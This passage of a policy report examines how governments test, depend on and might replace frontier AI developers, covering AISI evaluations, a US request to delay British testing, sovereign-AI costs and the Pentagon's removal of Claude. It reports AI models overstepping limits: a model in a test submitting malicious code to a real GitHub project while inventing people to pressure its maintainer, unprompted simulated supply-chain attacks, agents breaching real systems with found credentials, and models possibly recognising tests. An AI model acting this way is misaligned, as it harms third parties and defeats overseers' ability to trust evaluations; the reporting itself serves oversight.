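The British budget figure comes from the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which also reports that the government allotted the institute £240 million in 2025. That would last between three and four years at £66 million a year. The American figure understates what the US government can do, because its intelligence agencies have far larger budgets, though how much of that they spend on testing models is not public.

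The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers but has not had the best access to models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable. The AI Office couldn't yet enforce its rules then. Even now, its power to test covers models on the EU market, which arguably excludes a model offered only to American organisations.

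### What the evaluators have found for themselves

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the best example of governments measuring a model whose developer had no obligations to them. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due to be published.

They used two main tests, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code they like. The most capable closed models reached that stage in 20 of the 41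 tasks on average.

The other test was AISI's 32-step network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Even with only ten attempts, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide.

These numbers allow only a rough comparison. The American models were tested with their safeguards disabled, so their scores reflect the most they can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

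The assessment helps a government judge what it would lose without American models. In July 2026 the open-weight alternative, Kimi K3, was clearly weaker at cyber operations, though it could occasionally break into a weakly defended network. The assessment doesn't show how well Kimi K3 would summarise intelligence reports or plan logistics.

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra concerned behaviour more than skill. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems rely on) without being asked, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported a rate of 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber filters were off during these tests, so the rate doesn't apply to the public version.

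The institute made its third finding by accident. In July, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 failed to get protected information out of a simulated network. It then turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* how the model submitted malicious code and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

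AISI and Anthropic both published analyses on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI found that the model often acknowledged that it might harm a real person but continued.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If models can recognise tests, good results become harder to trust, for the developer as much as for the government. The episode also shows that a state evaluator can itself cause an incident. On 1 October AISI published an account of the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

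### The American request about British testing

The British institute's access to models is not guaranteed. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first letting AISI test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

The Financial Times broke the story. Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, says that British officials feared the start of a trend. Some suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but had no confirmation. The Financial Times had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

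Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote about this to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he also wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models representing capability jumps across the industry. His point is fair for the industry as a whole, but Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of AISI's main subjects.

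Parliament also had trouble getting information. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that his committee had asked AISI for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

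The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He had met President Trump on 22 September and was spending the week at the United Nations pitching a leading role for AISI in AI regulation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos Preview in April and Astra in September, unless the policy only required that the Americans go first. Even then, AISI could get no time with a model before release if the US review lasted until launch day.

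It also isn't certain that the request explains the missing model. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the company declined to comment. According to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), Anthropic had suspended outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for about a month and resumed it around the end of August. The pause may have left outsiders little time with Mythos 5.1. But it can't be the whole explanation if the Financial Times is right that similar American organisations had access. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners abroad.

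Politico said OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose between refusing AISI and displeasing the White House, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. AISI had no legal right to the models, so neither company would have broken British law by refusing.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI would keep its early access and that he was very confident it could test the latest models. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the reversal. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be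 "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain therefore got its access back less than three weeks after the request became public, although it is unclear whether AISI has since tested Mythos 5.1. The episode is better evidence of the US government's power over a dependent state than of the developers' power. Anthropic and OpenAI gained nothing obvious from shutting AISI out, and they lost some free testing.

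### Incidents that governments heard about from companies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained unauthorised access to files, some of which were not public. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 23 September.

The Australian government was the victim of the intrusion, and OpenAI didn't tell it until at least ten weeks later. OpenAI may have known for weeks and said nothing, or it may not have noticed what its agent had done. The second would be more worrying, because a law requiring prompt disclosure can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. Public accounts give no sign that Australia's monitoring caught the intrusion first.

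Britain was in a similar position over the Hugging Face breach in July. On 4 September, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gave more details, describing four models that had reached real systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read somebody's personal data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The newspaper,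 drawing on Reuters, says these incidents had not been public before. Anthropic had admitted to similar breaches in the summer, so some of the incidents may be the same. The company may also have told agencies privately. Still, the public learned the details because a company selling shares has to tell investors about its risks.

Developers do have some reporting duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and California has required large developers to report certain safety incidents since January 2026. The US task force that Trump announced in October said on the 9th that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters' account doesn't mention a law behind that demand. Without one, a company could probably ignore it, though doing so might damage its relations with the administration.

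### Whether governments can keep up

Governments seem to have the skill to keep up with AI, though people often claim they can't. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

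Testing models also costs much less than building them. Anthropic's revenue in May was running at nearly $130 million a day, more than AISI's annual budget. The £1.6 billion the British government says it is investing in sovereign AI would fund the institute for 24 years. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the price of one full run of a simulated attack on a realistic company network at about £65, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. The expensive part is hiring people who can design such a test and interpret the result.

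Those people have to keep designing new tests, because a test becomes less useful for comparing models once several can complete it, as has happened with AISI's 32-step network. The developers face the same problem. Designing new tests costs far less than training a model, so a well-funded institute should be able to do it. But most countries have nothing comparable to AISI and have to rely on what it and CAISI publish.

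Lack of access limits governments much more than lack of skill. Within two months, Anthropic paused outside cyber testing for its own reasons and the White House asked two companies to make AISI wait. Neither AISI nor CAISI could have forced a developer to continue. Developers have reasons to allow testing, including the free security work and the credibility of an official test. But those reasons are weakest when a company has something to hide, which is when a government would most want to test its models.

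Testing shortly before release can also miss earlier dangers. The Hugging Face breach occurred during an OpenAI evaluation, with safeguards reduced, before the models were public. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and neglect how companies contain and deploy their models, which is where that failure happened. An institute that receives a finished model a few weeks before launch would not have observed that evaluation.

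Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, could help governments judge what models can do. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed his company to accepting them whether or not others did. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. There was already a partial precedent in the work of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, which examined what OpenAI's agents had done after the Hugging Face breach and published its findings in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, a level of detail that a government would have struggled to get from outside.

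But METR arrived after the damage, and an embedded evaluator would ideally notice trouble as it happened. How much the pledges would help governments depends on who picks the evaluators, what they are allowed to see and whether they can report to officials without the company's permission. Developers could still send them away, since they would be there only by consent. It is unclear whether either company has embedded an evaluator. The external auditors promised under the White House accord may come first, but they might check a company's internal controls without testing its models.

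## Whether governments could build the models themselves

A government that could produce its own frontier model would have a strong fallback in any dispute with a developer. The replication gap is the time, money and skill a government would need to produce a comparable model without the developer. The size of the gap depends on what the government wants, because people use "building our own AI" to mean four very different projects.

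The most ambitious option is to train at the frontier, which means building a model from scratch that matches the world's best, and doing so again each time the best improves. Matching last year's frontier costs much less, because better methods and chips keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability. Sovereign inference requires no training, only computers to run the model and weights that someone else has published or licensed. A government could also take over an existing developer, with its staff, weights and computers.

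Only a developer's home government could attempt to take it over, whatever legal route it used. The government would have the model on the first day, so it would start level with the frontier, but it would fall behind if the researchers left. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. Cloud companies also own much of the computing power that developers use, so the government would have to take over those contracts too.

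### What frontier training needs

Chips are the hardest input to get. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending and computing power, estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. China's experience shows how hard it is to catch up without American chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

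Money may not be enough to get the computing capacity a government would need. An informal analysis in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing by a factor of 3 to 4 each year, and demand by a factor of about 10. A government that started buying now would compete with companies that placed their orders long ago.

Electricity adds more delay than expense to building a model. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, but energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. European industry pays roughly twice the American price for power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, which would add only 2 to 6 percent to the total cost.

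Governments are stronger in capital than in any other input, though the sums are now large even for them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The US government spent $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, which would have covered about one month of Anthropic's spending in that quarter. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

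Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs in Epoch AI's study of GPT-4 and similar models, but frontier labs employ relatively few people. Anthropic's revenue of roughly $14 million per employee implies a workforce of only a few thousand, so a rich state could in principle hire a comparable team. That team might still depend on American tools. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that AI coding agents already do much of the work in frontier labs, and that the best agents by far are American. If he is right, researchers who moved to a European lab would be much slower without these products, which their former employers or the US government could withhold.

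A new entrant also lacks the know-how that developers have built up through years of failed experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, about $500 million, or just under 10 percent, went into the runs that produced its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong, and the equivalent figures were about 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai.

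A follower should be able to skip many of these experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, as does Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's, at about 12 percent, when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

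### How fast the cost moves

Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion today. According to 2024 estimates, the cost of such runs multiplies by 3.5 each year, and the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves every eight months. In a year, a frontier run would cost $3.5 billion, while a run that matched today's frontier would cost roughly $350 million ($1 billion divided by 2^1.5, because twelve months is one and a half halvings). A state that accepted a model one year behind the frontier would therefore pay about a tenth of the frontier price.

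Newer figures only partly support the growth rate in training costs. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard still gives 3.5 times a year. Training runs use 5 times as much computing power each year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much, which together imply that costs grow about 3.4 times a year. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's own database to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run costs only about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, which means costs have roughly doubled each year. The slower rate may reflect missing data, because developers seldom disclose what they spend. They may also have moved money from single giant runs into other kinds of training.

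The eight-month figure is at least as uncertain. Ho and colleagues, who published it in 2024, gave a range of about 5 to 14 months. It accounts only for better methods, and cheaper chips lower the cost further.

| Assumptions | New frontier after a year | Last year's level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier cost ×3.5, halving in 8 months | $3.5 billion | $350 million | 10 |
| The same, with chips 49 percent better per dollar | $3.5 billion | $240 million | 15 |
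| Slow: cost ×2, halving in 14 months, no better chips | $2 billion | $550 million | under 4 |
| Fast: cost ×4, halving in 5 months, better chips | $4 billion | $130 million | about 30 |

In every row, last year's model costs much less than the new frontier model, but the factor of ten is not reliable enough to base a budget on.

These prices cover only the final training run. If a government had to experiment as much as OpenAI or MiniMax did, the $350 million model would need $1.6 billion to $3.7 billion of computing, and a model at the new frontier would need $15 billion to $36 billion. Britain's £1.6 billion of sovereign AI funding would then buy one attempt at a model of last year's level, with little left over.

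Z.ai's accounts suggest that this is too pessimistic for a skilled team. The company spent $216 million on outside computing for research in the year to June 2025. Its GLM-5.3 is now the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, six to seven months behind the closed models. Z.ai's spending has probably risen since, and the figure leaves out computers it owns. Still, a few hundred million dollars a year, rather than a few billion, seems enough to keep a skilled company within a year of the frontier.

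Delay is more of a problem for a government that wants a frontier model. If it first spends two years building a data centre, the cost of a frontier training run will have risen from $1 billion to about $12 billion at the faster rate of growth, or $4 billion at the slower one.

### What national programmes have built, and what they import

In April 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched an index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) describes a version with 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. By August, the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries.

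Spending is highly concentrated. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, ten countries account for about 90 percent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine money already spent with money only announced, so they are a better guide to governments' ambitions than to the computers in operation.

The table draws on CNAS, Chavez, Woodward and Rogoyski, and Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026), a Carnegie study of India and the UAE.

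| | What it has or plans | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion of AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024; the Falcon, Jais and K2 Think models; a planned five-gigawatt campus | American chips and cloud services; a Chinese base model for K2 Think |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed company with over $100 billion planned; the Arabic model ALLaM | American technology; Meta's Llama as the base for ALLaM |
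| European Union | A plan to mobilise €200 billion; four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | AI chips |
| India | 38,000 GPUs in its public programme; the Sarvam and BharatGen language models | Chips and cloud services from American firms; Emirati money for a new supercomputer |
| Japan | One of the two largest disclosed budgets; domestic models and computing as a fallback | Chips and other parts of a global supply chain |

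All five import their most advanced chips. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index, down from 52 percent in the April edition, and the share of projects that name no foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent. Neither change is strong evidence of independence, because a project with no named partner can still run on imported chips.

The UAE is the clearest evidence that money isn't the only obstacle. It has spent more than anyone else on the list, yet its flagship reasoning model, K2 Think, is built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion "sovereign" cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and keeps its data in the emirate, but its operator, Oracle, is an American company subject to American law.

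Europe's problem is scale. Five gigafactories would together hold about 500,000 chips, slightly fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report at Colossus 2 alone.

Some countries train models from scratch. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, the run cost between $3 million and $8 million, less than one percent of the cost of a billion-dollar run. South Korea evidently knows how to train a large model, and A.X K1 trails the frontier partly because the country has chosen to spend less.

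A.X K1 is large for a sovereign model built from scratch. About two-thirds of such models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all of them lag far behind the frontier, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). They can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A model like this is enough for a ministry that needs confidential translation, but a ministry that needs to find flaws in its own networks before an enemy does will want a stronger one.

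Joshi describes the realistic goal as "managed interdependence", in which a country builds what it can and spreads its reliance across partners. The UAE and India, for example, have agreed on a supercomputer in India that will be funded by the UAE, use chips from the American firm Cerebras and follow Indian data rules. The deal gives India control over how it uses the machine but does little to replace a frontier developer.

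### What the US government could do without the companies

The United States already owns some of the world's fastest computers, which its Department of Energy runs at the national laboratories, mostly for scientific research and nuclear weapons work. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in AI training. The whole machine therefore has about 3 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

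Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, and training Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10^26. If El Capitan ran at 30 percent of its peak speed, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for this sort of work, it would need roughly 18 days to train GPT-4 and more than 14 months to train Grok 4, and it would do no work on the nuclear stockpile during that time.

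Newer machines would change this. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory. At the same efficiency, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so repeating that run would be closer to matching an older frontier model than to building a current one. The department's partners on Solstice are Nvidia and Oracle, so Washington could stop relying on Anthropic or OpenAI much sooner than on the American computer industry.

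Civilian researchers have less computing power. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that the National Science Foundation began in 2024, divides computing time among many academic projects, and companies donate part of that time.

The US national laboratories employ many experts in large-scale computing and hold classified data that no company has. They lack teams that have trained a frontier model, and federal salaries would make such teams hard to recruit. So far the government has preferred to use models built by companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where scientists from several laboratories could use it.

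The US government could afford its own programme. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, about 4 percent of a US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. But a programme that began today would need several years to assemble the chips and people that the companies already have. In a dispute with one developer, the government can turn to another within weeks or months, so its own model would matter mainly if all the developers refused it the same thing.

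### Open-weight models as a substitute

Dependent states could use open-weight models, which is cheaper than training their own, and this is a serious objection to everything above. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If so, a government could have nearly the best model available.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, takes this furthest. He argues that a government with a model's weights controls the capability on its own terms, since no supplier can withdraw it. He also argues that frontier training no longer gives a company a lasting advantage, but this claim is less well supported. One of his main pieces of evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with a reported training cost of under $6 million. The figure is much weaker evidence than he suggests, because DeepSeek itself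 wrote in its report on the underlying model that the cost excluded earlier research and experiments, which usually take up most of a developer's computing.

Governments can also afford to run models on hardware they control. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million more. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, so one copy fits on about 15 Blackwell chips, not counting working memory. The 4,000 chips in Abu Dhabi could hold more than 200 copies, each able to serve many officials at once.

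A state that built its own models could still depend on foreign chips, but losing its chip supply would hurt it much more slowly than losing access to a foreign model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, customers lost access that evening. If the United States stopped selling chips to a country, the chips already installed there would keep working for years.

How much the remaining lag matters depends on the task. Leicht points out that a few months may not matter in research if a new product takes two years to reach the market. He also thinks a small lead could compound as innovation speeds up, though that is a forecast. Cyber operations are the clearest current example of a task where months matter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag in cyber operations at six to seven months as of October. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as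 AISI estimated in February, closed models can handle tasks about two and a half times as long as open-weight models can. The joint tests of Kimi K3 also found a clear gap. A defender could use an open-weight model for most routine work but would still be exposed to an attacker with a better model.

The larger risk is that developers stop publishing the models that national projects build on. Among 23 national projects that had disclosed a base model, Chavez counted 36 uses of such models, and 14 were of Meta's Llama. Meta has since declined to publish the weights of Muse Spark in its current form, after its reviewers rated the model's chemical and biological abilities as high risk before safeguards. Alibaba, whose Qwen gained one new national project per quarter in 2025, has signalled that it will also become more closed. Both companies had commercial reasons to publish, and neither is obliged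 to keep publishing models for foreign governments to use.

Governments could also restrict access to open-weight models. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. An association of small technology companies wrote to officials in protest, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for restrictions. Beijing could also restrict exports of Chinese models, for instance if someone used one against Chinese targets.

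Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with enough computers to run them, rather than rely on downloading them later. This is cheap and sensible. It protects a state against losing the models it has, but those models will fall further behind newer ones. Given today's cyber lag of half a year, a state that received no new weights for a year would be a year and a half behind.

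### A jointly funded allied model

Several states could share the cost of a model that none of them could train alone. Leicht estimates that a joint project by Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea would cost about $500 billion over four years, and expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion. The project would need around 3 million Blackwell-class chips.

His total is plausible as an order of magnitude. Woodward and Rogoyski give 130 to 180 megawatts for 100,000 chips, so 3 million would need 4 to 5 gigawatts. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the data centres and chips would cost $150 billion to $200 billion. The rest of his total would have to cover staff, running costs and replacements for outdated chips. At $125 billion a year, the project would cost less than 0.5% of the members' combined GDP.

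It may also be too little. OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year. One more tripling from $50 billion would take it past $125 billion in 2027, before an allied project had finished its first large data centre. That growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the developers' plans go well beyond their profits and perhaps beyond what they can raise. The allies would in effect be relying on private investment to slow down.

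Governments would also need American cooperation. The chips come from Nvidia, which would like more customers, but the US government decides on exports. Leicht doubts that an administration frightened by Fable 5 would let other countries buy the means to build an equivalent outside its control. It could also retaliate in unrelated areas, such as tariffs or intelligence sharing. Finance ministries would see a speculative project with no obvious buyers for the product. Leicht concludes that governments probably won't build their own models, though he thinks doing so is the only complete protection if frontier AI turns out to matter as much as some people expect.

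Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it access to GPS. Galileo began offering services in 2016, more than a decade after European governments approved it. It was still useful because people needed accurate positions as much as before, whereas an AI model that arrived ten years late would be obsolete.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a US-led partnership with allied governments and companies. It would start with a pilot, grow in stages and eventually absorb the separate frontier projects into a few highly secure sites. This solves the problem of chips, since the country that controls them would run the project. But allies would still depend on Washington unless each received a copy of the weights. Since the June directive, which came after Belfield's paper, allies would want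 a promise of the weights that a later administration could not easily revoke. It is hard to think of one, other than having the weights on their own computers from the start.

A smaller project looks more promising. A group of states could pool a few billion dollars to train a model about a year behind the frontier, publish the weights, and do this again every year. On the figures above, this is affordable even if the members have to run most of the experiments themselves. Its main value would be as insurance in case Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot stop publishing their models. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are already training their own models, so between them they have much of the money and some of the skill, but their separate programmes are too small to get close to the frontier. The members would have to agree on who hosts the computers and whose languages and industries come first,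 and to keep paying in years when a free Chinese model was better than theirs.

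## What dependence is, tested on the Pentagon's removal of Claude

Few governments are likely to build their own frontier model, so a government that falls out with its developer will usually have to buy from another one. Its dependence on the original developer can be measured by how long the switch takes and what gets worse in the meantime. The US military made such a switch in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its classified systems during a war with Iran.

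### Sensitivity and vulnerability

A state depends on a supplier if it could replace the supplier only slowly, at high cost or with a serious loss of capability. This definition combines two things that the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye separated in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how much and how quickly a change harms a country before it has had time to adjust. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has adjusted as well as it can. In their example, two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil may look equally sensitive to a price rise. But if one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost and the other has no domestic oil, the second is far more vulnerable.

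Keohane and Nye thought vulnerability was the better guide to power, because a threat that would hurt for years gives more leverage than one that would hurt for a few months. But adjusting takes time, and a dispute can reach a crisis before anyone has finished. A replacement that will work by autumn is little help to an army that loses its targeting software just before an offensive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency gets value of 100 a month from a model, and that this falls to 40 when the developer cuts it off overnight. The agency spends 90 on installing a rival model over six months, during which the monthly value climbs steadily to 95, so it loses 195 in value over that period. Its sensitivity is the immediate loss of 60 a month, and its vulnerability is the 90 it has to spend plus the 5 a month it continues to lose for as long as the old model would have been better. If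 it can keep the old model running while it installs the new one, it avoids nearly all of the 195.

### One supplier or all of them

An airline can stop buying from Boeing because it can buy from Airbus instead. It still depends on the two companies together, which would become clear if both refused it the same thing.

A government can likewise be able to do without any one frontier developer but not without all of them at once. If it drops one, it can turn to the others. If they all insist on the same condition, it has to use an open-weight model or build its own, and either would be behind the frontier. The developers could all insist on the same condition without conspiring, because they hire from the same pool of researchers, who may object to the same uses.

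A government's dependence on the developers as a group matters much less for anything they compete over, such as price or speed of delivery, because each gains by offering better terms than the rest. It matters most for conditions they all care about. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such a condition, but only Anthropic held out for it.

### How Claude got into classified systems

Anthropic reached the military largely through other companies. By November 2024 it had partnered with Amazon's cloud business and with Palantir, whose data-analysis software the US military uses widely. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to an Anthropic court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*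 (2026) notes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The military used Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. The military may also have used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

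In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except two, which its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* identifies as those on the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has described a much longer list. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He may have had the original usage policy in mind. If Anthropic's account is right, the talks did not fail over those terms.

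The Pentagon denied planning to use Claude for either purpose, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Michael said that federal law and department policy already barred both uses, and that at some point people have to trust the military, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). This makes it sound as if the two sides were fighting over uses that neither wanted.

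But they may have disagreed about what counts as surveillance. One unnamed source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. American agencies can often buy such data without a warrant, so using a model to analyze millions of people's records might be lawful and still count as mass surveillance to Anthropic.

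### Two designations and a war

Hegseth made his announcement on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March, using two separate statutes. On 5 March the Pentagon said publicly that it had informed Anthropic of the designation, "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026). The US government normally reserves this penalty for companies from rival countries, such as China's Huawei. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

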